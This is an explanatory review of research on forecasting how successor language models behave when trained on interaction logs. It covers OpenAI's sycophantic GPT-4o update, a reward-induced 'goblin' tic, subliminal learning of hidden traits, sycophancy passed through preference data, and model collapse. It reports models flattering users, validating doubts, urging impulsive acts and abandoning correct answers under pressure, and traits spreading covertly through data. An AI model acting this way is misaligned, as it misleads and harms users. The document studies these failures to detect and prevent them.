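In conversations with real users, sycophancy by either the user or the model predicted more sycophancy by the other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A developer who relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that the model corrects for a flattering user.

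The feedback loop between user and model is weak from one turn to the next. When a user's message scores one point higher for sycophancy, the model's next reply scores about 0.15 points higher, which predicts an increase of only about 0.009 points in the user's following message. This estimate leaves out each side's tendency to continue as before, which could make the effect last longer. The figures are also correlations, and a turn to happier subjects could make both sides warmer without either influencing the other.

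Between 2023 and 2025, the share of the study's participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This suggests that people's standards may change more slowly than their habits. However, people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and nearly half edited theirs when given the chance.

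### Can simulated users fill the gap?

A simulator that reacted as people do would let a developer see, before release, how conversations with a candidate model might unfold. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users ranked the four models overall in the same order as real users, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. A simulated participant's favorite model matched the real person's 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model that a real person ranked first was also the one they rated highest in the same conversations 68.8% of the time.

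The models' replies also scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy with simulated users than with people. Training on human preferences raised sycophancy by 0.50 points in the human conversations, so the error from using a simulator was almost as large as the effect a developer might want to measure. The difference arose partly because the simulated users wrote polished, agreeable messages and tended to choose subjects such as remote work, while real users also raised abortion and immigration.

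Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly basic kind of simulator, so better ones may avoid some of these errors. But a stronger language model is not enough. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

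The simulated customers gave all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person might have complained. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. A developer who used these simulators to forecast success after release would overestimate it, and training with them could pass the same error on to the successor.

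*SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in multi-turn evaluations. The *PRISM-X* results support this for ranking models. Forecasting depends more on whether the simulator responds to a model change as real users would, which a general resemblance to users doesn't guarantee. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which tested six simulators on 351 real work sessions, warns that checking resemblance at only one level can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal or ignores a constraint.

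Training the simulator on real logs would make it sound more like real users, but those users had adapted to the current model. If they had given up asking it for arithmetic, for example, even a perfect simulator of them would not ask a new model for arithmetic.

### Why old prefixes can still work

The DALL-E experiment and OpenAI's study can both be right despite their apparent conflict, partly because they measured different things. Jahani and colleagues measured how much of an improvement came from users in the DALL-E experiment, and found it was about half. Williams and colleagues, in OpenAI's study, found that old prefixes caused modest error in the rates themselves, where a change in users' behavior has to be large to be noticeable.

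Much older conversations also produced usable forecasts of rates. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three GPT-5-series models, the forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat users had been talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about two years earlier, on a different service, so the extra error reflects more than user adaptation. The old conversations were less useful for comparing models. Forecasts based on them correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

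OpenAI's outcomes cover three weeks, so the 2.5-fold limit includes only the changes ChatGPT users made in that time. If they resemble the DALL-E and WildChat users, many would have adjusted their wording by then. If they resemble Cursor's developers, who took four to six weeks to start sending harder tasks, the limit would leave out most of the change in what they ask for.

A developer could measure the early part of this adaptation before release by repeating the DALL-E experiment with a chatbot. The developer would randomly assign paid participants to the current model or the candidate, then run each group's prompts on both models. A 25-minute session would show how people reword their requests, but finding out which new tasks they bring would take weeks of access to the candidate.

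## Why can training on logs produce behavior the logs did not suggest?

A developer forecasting the dispositions of a successor it hasn't trained yet has only the logs, the other training data and a training plan. OpenAI has twice trained a model with a disposition that nobody at the company intended, and worked out the likely cause only after release. Later experiments help explain why such results are hard to foresee from the data.

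### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own before OpenAI combined them. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report an experiment that separates the effects of the individual changes.

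Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. In a made-up example, the primary signal subtracts 0.3 points from a flattering reply and has 80% of the weight, while user ratings add 0.5 points and have the other 20%. A flattering reply then loses 0.14 points overall, so training discourages flattery. Suppose two changes each move 10 percentage points of weight to user ratings. Either change alone would look safe when tested, because a flattering reply would still lose 0.06 points. Together they produce a gain of 0.02 points, so training encourages flattery.

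A small difference in reward can have a large effect on the trained model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the starting model. A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering reply and a plain one start out equally likely, and the flattering one scores 0.02 points higher. With the same log and the same reward model, the trained model flatters 73% of the time if λ is 0.02 and 98% of the time if λ is 0.005.

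Someone who had read the ratings beforehand might not have been alarmed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a check of three public datasets in which people chose between replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases with training pressure when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. A developer could check for this condition before training by sampling many replies from the starting model and scoring them with the planned mix of rewards.

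### Why user approval could not expose the fault

OpenAI tested the finished update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by users' ratings, their choices between two replies, and how much they use the product.

Those measures favor the same behavior as the new training signal. If people approve of flattery, a model that flatters more gets better ratings in both training and the test, so a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Usage figures have a similar weakness. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

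To detect the fault, OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy that did not depend on user approval. It had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

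Before training, OpenAI could have known that ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies, but not how much more agreeable the combined changes would make the model. After training, it could have measured this by replaying old conversations through the candidate model, which would probably have shown the change, provided that the grader checked for sycophancy.

### The goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The second case began with a harmless verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

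The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the production data contained a clue to the cause. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the increase had come from a fashion among users, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

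OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

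Fine-tuning on the model's outputs probably spread the habit further. Some rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins became training examples, and the model grew more likely to write about goblins. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

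A forecaster with only GPT-5.4's log could reasonably have expected the problem to shrink. Two-thirds of the mentions came from one personality, Nerdy, so removing it should have removed most of them. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's rate did fall. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

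OpenAI had designed the reward, and the recycled text came from its own training runs, so the known part of this feedback loop did not involve users. The production log helped researchers trace the cause to the reward signal, but they could have audited that signal before GPT-5.1.

In Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction telling GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. Logs recorded after this fix will contain fewer goblins than the model would otherwise produce, so a forecaster who counts goblins in them will underestimate the model's underlying tendency to mention them.

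OpenAI did not say how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from recycled examples, but an experiment by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that a small share can be enough. They rewrote the replies to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset to mention goblins, and made a similar change to 5% of a preference dataset. The resulting model discussed goblins in about half of its answers to a standard set of test tasks.

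*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) suggests that many surprising behaviors arise in a similar way. Developers combine many training datasets, each collected for its own purpose, and may never audit the whole. In one of the paper's experiments, a model had learned to reject true statements, partly because its training data contained many examples of rejecting false ones. Removing some of those examples, or adding examples of accepting true statements, reduced the problem.

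### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can sometimes pick up a trait from data that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A search for the word "goblin" can find examples that contain it, but might miss others that pass on the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of these lists. The student names cats as its favorite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

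If this happened with interaction logs, a successor could inherit the current model's dispositions from replies about spreadsheets or recipes, and nobody reading the replies would notice. But the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size is called its rank. When the trait was a love of wolves, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training on the number lists. After training, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

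The transfer also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the student's mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% of answers to 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt it had seen in training. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on traits.

A trait can be present in the training data even when the student doesn't show it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make a dataset of number lists most probable. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favorite animal. Their method also recovered the animal from data that had left students almost unchanged. When they added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, two Llama models that had shown little effect under the usual training picked up the trait. The same happened when they trained only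 the part of the model that represents individual tokens, so the effect does not require LoRA.

Usually the teacher and student must be versions of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction called a steering vector, and training on the teacher's outputs shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Different models represent concepts differently, so one model's direction usually has little meaning in another.

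The explanation also allows some prediction of which animals students will learn to favor. The researchers tested 16 animals by adding each one's vector directly to an untrained model. The animals this made the model favor were mostly the ones students later learned to favor, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and students did not learn to favor any of those four.

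A successor often shares a base model with its predecessor, which is the most favorable condition for subliminal learning. But *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples from a teacher with one strong trait. Real logs are more mixed. Some apparent transfer may also be noise. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's preferences drift during fine-tuning even when the data come from a teacher with no special preference. A developer therefore needs a comparison run on neutral data before attributing a change to the teacher.

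### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preference data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in the ordinary training of OLMo 3, a series of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer, for example by telling the model it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the next training stage.

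That stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The training data contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user made a factual correction, none of which showed sycophancy. Chosen replies agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% vs. 6.4%).

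The sycophancy came from the models that wrote the replies. In half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen reply, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

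They then trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. So a developer could have made a useful forecast of a trained model's sycophancy by testing its two teachers, without reading any of the training data.

The researchers removed the 60,000 most suspicious examples with a filtering method that had worked against other unwanted behaviors, but sycophancy stayed the same. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

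The result applies most directly to developers who train on pairs of replies from two models, such as the current model and an older one. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone produced less than half the increase. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

Hu and colleagues found that even a subset of real preference data can carry a hidden trait from one model to another. From 740,000 pairs, they picked the 25,000 whose chosen replies a model instructed to be sycophantic would most favor. Training on this subset made four unrelated models more sycophantic than training on a random subset did. A developer that filters its logs by an automatic score could likewise select for a trait without meaning to.

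### When does sycophancy form?

If sycophancy came entirely from training on preferences, a developer could focus on that stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) looked for its origin in 741 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from 30 series of open models, and 504 were from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

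In each trial, a model read a short account of someone's action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The researchers inserted a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as though the model had already given it. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The difference between the second verdicts after disagreement and those after a neutral remark measures how much the model gives in to pressure.

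Most models already tended to change their verdicts when given an opposing opinion before developers trained them as assistants. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction-style text to the training data. In another series, Apertus, the effect stayed small until supervised fine-tuning. The effect typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released model, rising in some series and falling in others.

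Which questions a model gives in on under pressure is mostly determined during later training. Huang and Cai compared how well different checkpoints predicted where a released model would give in, after accounting for verdicts that it changed even without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%.

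Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base, but in the peanut example they reacted very differently when the user disagreed. Hermes-3's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's assistant rose from 49% to 60%.

This limits what a developer can learn from the current model's log. Suppose the log shows the model gives in on questions about diet but not law. A successor trained differently from the same base might give in equally often overall, but on law instead of diet. An intermediate checkpoint of the successor is a better guide. For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which each model gave in most. The list for the checkpoint after preference training included 90% of the questions on the final model's list, while the list for a related model included 50%.

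Huang and Cai's results seem to conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, who found a steep rise in sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B during preference training. Huang and Cai found a modest fall for the same released model, but they measured the change from the base model, whereas Blank and colleagues measured it from the fine-tuned one. The tests also differed. One used the model's own correct answers to factual questions, and the other used inserted verdicts on moral questions. A forecast that a successor will be "more sycophantic" therefore has to specify the test and the starting point.

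Huang and Cai's test is also limited because it used 240 moral accounts with two possible verdicts, which is far from the open-ended advice people ask chatbots for. Developers also changed the data, the training method and other things at the same stage, so the test can show when a pattern formed but not which change caused it.

### Forecasting traits from the training data

Several research groups have tried to predict a model's traits from its training data before training. One approach uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers record a model's internal activity while it shows a trait and while it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes earlier work in which these vectors predicted the personality changes from narrow fine-tuning.

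They work reasonably well as an alarm during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked partly trained models along a vector for "evil" to detect when training on a narrow flaw had made a model misbehave broadly. Two versions of the alarm each went off wrongly in 8.4% of harmless cases, and they missed 14.7% and 16.6% of harmful cases, respectively. This alarm requires a partly trained model, so it can't warn developers before training begins.

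Persona vectors can also screen data in advance, but only for traits that someone has chosen to look for, and OpenAI would have had no reason to prepare a vector for goblins. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) checked training texts against eight traits and points out that this method can't flag a problem nobody anticipated.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's internal activity over the training examples, add that average to the untrained model's activity, and ask it questions. They tested the method on data that looked harmless but that shifted the model's preferences. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of the datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite:

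| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York was completely wrong. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and picked the best result, but a developer making a real forecast would not know which strength to use.

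Bhalla and colleagues did better with ordinary preference data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts. They measured which groups of features were stronger in chosen replies than in rejected ones, predicted that training would strengthen these groups, then trained the model to check. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. The researchers also correctly predicted that the data would make the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests.

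The predictions accounted for only 58% of the variation in behavior tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds made up about 0.1% of the data. This seriously limits forecasts of failures that occur only in certain conversations, such as flattery about a speculative physics theory, one of the behaviors the researchers found.

The largest test of such forecasts is *Alignment Forecasting* by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. Forecasters had to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of misbehavior.

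Leading language models were poor at this when asked directly. Each model's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Seventeen models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast how training would affect them scored 0.45.

The best method scored 0.80. It has a language model read the dataset and rate how strongly the data pushes toward a specific misbehavior and toward misbehavior in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehavior appeared in other training runs and how often the model already showed it. The general rating mattered far more than the specific one. On a balanced set of cases, the method was right 69.7% of the time.

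The method's probabilities were also modestly more accurate than a simple base rate. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the method.

These results come from supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples at a time, many of them written to cause problems. A developer's logs are far larger and mostly harmless. Chen and colleagues also used their method to remove risky examples from a real dataset. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

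None of these methods has been shown to work for reinforcement learning, where both of OpenAI's problems apparently began. The replies that shape the model are generated during training, so the developer can inspect only the prompts and the reward signals beforehand. The developer could have the current model write several replies to each prompt, score them and look for features that the high-scoring ones share, much as OpenAI did when it investigated the goblins. But this check would miss any high-scoring replies that the successor may learn to write and the current model would almost never produce.

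## What do simulations of many model generations show?

No developer has logs from twenty generations of a chatbot, so researchers have to simulate the effects of twenty rounds of retraining. Most simulations repeat a cycle in which a model produces outputs, a person or program decides which ones to keep, and the next model trains on those.

A simulation's result depends largely on four choices: how much data from people enters each round, whether the researchers keep data from earlier rounds, who selects the outputs, and how users respond when the model changes.

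The design comes from research on recommender systems, which choose videos or products for people and then learn from their clicks. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) summarizes earlier findings that a recommender optimized only for accuracy can create an echo chamber, in which minority users see less of what they like and stop using the platform. One remedy is to recommend each kind of item in proportion to the user's interest in it.

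Researchers still disagree about whether real recommenders create echo chambers. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) list simulations, randomized trials and observational studies that found them, along with studies that found the opposite, and note that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. They also point out that a recommender adapts to each user separately, while a chatbot's developer mostly trains one model on everybody's preferences. Any loss of variety in a chatbot could therefore affect all users at once.

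### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when nobody selects the outputs in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard text dataset. They then cut the dataset into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

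The experiments measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real data had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on artificial data, performance worsened, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's wording, though the models still learned some of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly.

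Over the generations, rare material disappears first, and the outputs eventually become nearly uniform. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose a model writes one reply in a thousand in a rare dialect, and the next model trains on a thousand of its replies. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in the dialect. In that case, even a model that copies its training set perfectly will never use the dialect. Imperfect training adds further errors. Later generations also produced text that the original model would almost never have written.

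Discarding the old data makes the loss permanent. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. This is closer to what developers do, since they rarely throw data away. The result suggests that collapse is avoidable, but it doesn't show what happens to a model's dispositions. A chatbot could keep writing fluent, varied English while flattering its users more in every generation. The paper leaves the effect of people filtering the outputs to future work.

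### How fast does an early error fade?

Hardt derives a formula for a simpler case in which every model matches its training data exactly. A share λ of the training text comes from the previous model, and the rest comes from people, whose writing never changes. Each round multiplies the model's deviation from human text by λ, so after t rounds a fraction λ^t of the initial deviation remains. With 90% synthetic text, about 35% of the deviation remains after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. With 50% synthetic text, about 0.1% remains after ten rounds.

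If all the text is synthetic, λ is 1 and the deviation never changes. Shumailov and colleagues' models got worse in this situation because small samples and imperfect training added new errors each round. The formula doesn't include these errors.

The deviation can still disappear if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, 9% of the deviation remains after ten rounds, and that eventually disappears too. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, half of the deviation remains forever.

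Keeping all the old data slows the correction. Suppose the first model trained on a flawed dataset, and each round adds a batch of the same size that is 90% synthetic. Under Hardt's formula for this case, 81% of the deviation would remain after ten rounds, and it would take more than 50,000 rounds to fall to 35%. Accumulation therefore preserves what was in the original data, including rare dialects and mistakes.

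These results assume that people keep writing as they did before the model existed. Suppose instead that human text moves 5% of the way toward the model's each round, and that people don't drift back. With 90% synthetic training text, the model moves 10% of the way toward human text in the same round. The two converge a third of the way from the original human text to the original model, so a third of the deviation becomes permanent. If human text moves 10% of the way each round, half of the deviation becomes permanent.

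A developer who compared the model only with current human text would see the gap close and might conclude that the model no longer had the error. Comparing both with older human text would show that human writing had changed too.

### When models supply the labels

Taori and Hashimoto studied a loop in which models label data for their successors. For example, people let software tag their photos, and a developer later collects the tagged photos for training. Each round adds some examples that people labeled and some that the latest model labeled, and the next model trains on all the examples collected so far.

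Whether bias grows depends on how a model handles uncertainty. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every woman a nurse, which makes the next training set more lopsided. A model that chooses "nurse" two-thirds of the time will keep the proportions the same.

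The researchers ran three experiments. In the versions shown here, the model labeled or wrote 80% of the new examples:

| Task | Measure | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photos, half of them of dogs | Share labeled "dog" | About 50% | 0.8 points higher |
| Labeling people in photos, where 70% of the training labels were "female" | Share labeled "female" | 90% | 97% |
| Completing sentences by random sampling | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 |
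| Completing sentences by beam search | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Beam search looks for the most probable text instead of choosing words partly by chance, and the extra quotation marks were a sign of repetitive writing. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so their models may have deteriorated faster than chatbots that sample words would.

A developer can use the first generation to estimate a limit on how much bias can grow. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total increase is at most δ(m + k)/m, where δ is the most that one round of training adds to the bias in its data, m is the number of new examples from people, and k is the number from the model. The limit is 5δ when 80% of new examples come from the model and 2δ when 50% do.

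The dog experiment stayed well within its limit. For gender, the first model was already 20 points above its training data, so the limit was 100 points, which no result could exceed. Repetition under beam search exceeded the estimated limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and with beam search, later models may add more than the first did. They also assumed that people keep taking the same kinds of photos, or writing the same kinds of prompts, whatever the model does. This is plausible for photo tags but not for a chatbot.

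### Retraining on what people prefer

In most logs, users' reactions help decide which outputs the developer keeps. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a loop. Users see several outputs and pick one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much they like it. The next model trains on the chosen outputs.

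The researchers prove that if the model trains only on outputs that users chose, users' average liking for its outputs rises to the highest level that the first model could produce, and less popular outputs disappear. When users choose among a very large number of outputs, t rounds of training have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the first model, so the penalty weakens with each round.

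A slight preference is therefore enough to produce a strong bias over many rounds. If a flattering reply and a plain one start out equally likely, and users prefer the flattering one by 0.1, the model flatters 73% of the time after ten rounds and 99% after 50.

Selection can also change traits that nobody selected for. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on the pictures that a separate program could classify most confidently. They didn't select pictures by subject, such as ships or frogs, but the program gave some subjects higher confidence scores than others, so the mix of subjects became more and more uneven. OpenAI's goblins may have spread in a similar way, through a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

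When two-thirds of the training pictures were real photos, the mix stayed roughly even, and the confidence scores still rose before leveling off. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model from people who deliberately chose bad outputs.

### When users' preferences follow the model

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes move toward whatever the model produces. They prove that with no real data, the system can settle on any single kind of output, and whichever kind starts far enough ahead takes over. With enough real data, the system reaches the same mixture of outputs from every starting point.

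One simulation started with an image generator that made about 10% of its pictures in each of ten classes. In each round, the model made 10,000 pictures, simulated users selected 5,000, and the next model trained on those. When the users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes made up over 95% of the pictures after 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. When real photos made up 90% of the training data, the mix stayed nearly even in both cases.

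However, the experiment is weak evidence about changing tastes. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, and the class that took over was the one they liked at the start, so fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result. The researchers also found that one class took over whether preferences adapted faster or slower.

The theory also does not establish how much real data is enough. At the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees a single outcome only if less than about one training example in ten billion is synthetic, yet the experiment was stable when one in ten was. The researchers describe the constants in the proof as worst-case, so the true threshold could be almost anywhere above the guaranteed one.

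The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four expensive classes above 8% of the output. When half the training data was an even mix of real photos, the four classes ended at between 5.9% and 7.7%. When they chose real photos that favored those classes, making a third of the training data real was enough.

Qiu and colleagues apply the same idea to beliefs. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI's opinion, which is itself based on their opinions. Nobody allows for this, so people count their own views, repeated by the AI, as new evidence. The group settles on a confident false answer whenever the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 people, that happens once the AI and each person give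 the other's stated confidence more than a tenth of its full weight.

They also ran a simulation with 100 language-model agents that held opinions on contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another language model, presented to the agents as an expert, read all their opinions and sent back a summary, and the agents then revised their views. After 200 rounds, the agents had converged near one extreme on each of the four topics. The experiment tested only how opinions circulate, because no model was retrained. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the topic, and both choices make convergence more likely.

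The same paper tests for the effect in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version could change what people write even if it learned nothing from earlier users.

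### Selection as a hidden reward

Repeated selection can also improve a model. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the answers. The researchers added the correct ones to those from earlier generations and fine-tuned the next model on the collection. If several generations had solved the same puzzle, the researchers kept only the shortest solution.

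After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block puzzles as before, three times as many box-pushing puzzles and five times as many planetary rover puzzles. In the block puzzles, the first model rarely found plans longer than 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35 steps.

Selection accounted for most of the improvement. On the block puzzles, the number solved rose from 52 to 154 with selection and to 79 without it, even though the last generation's unselected training set was 11 times as large as the selected one. The researchers trained and tested on the same puzzles, so part of the gain could come from solutions the model had already seen, but that can't explain the new puzzles it solved in each generation.

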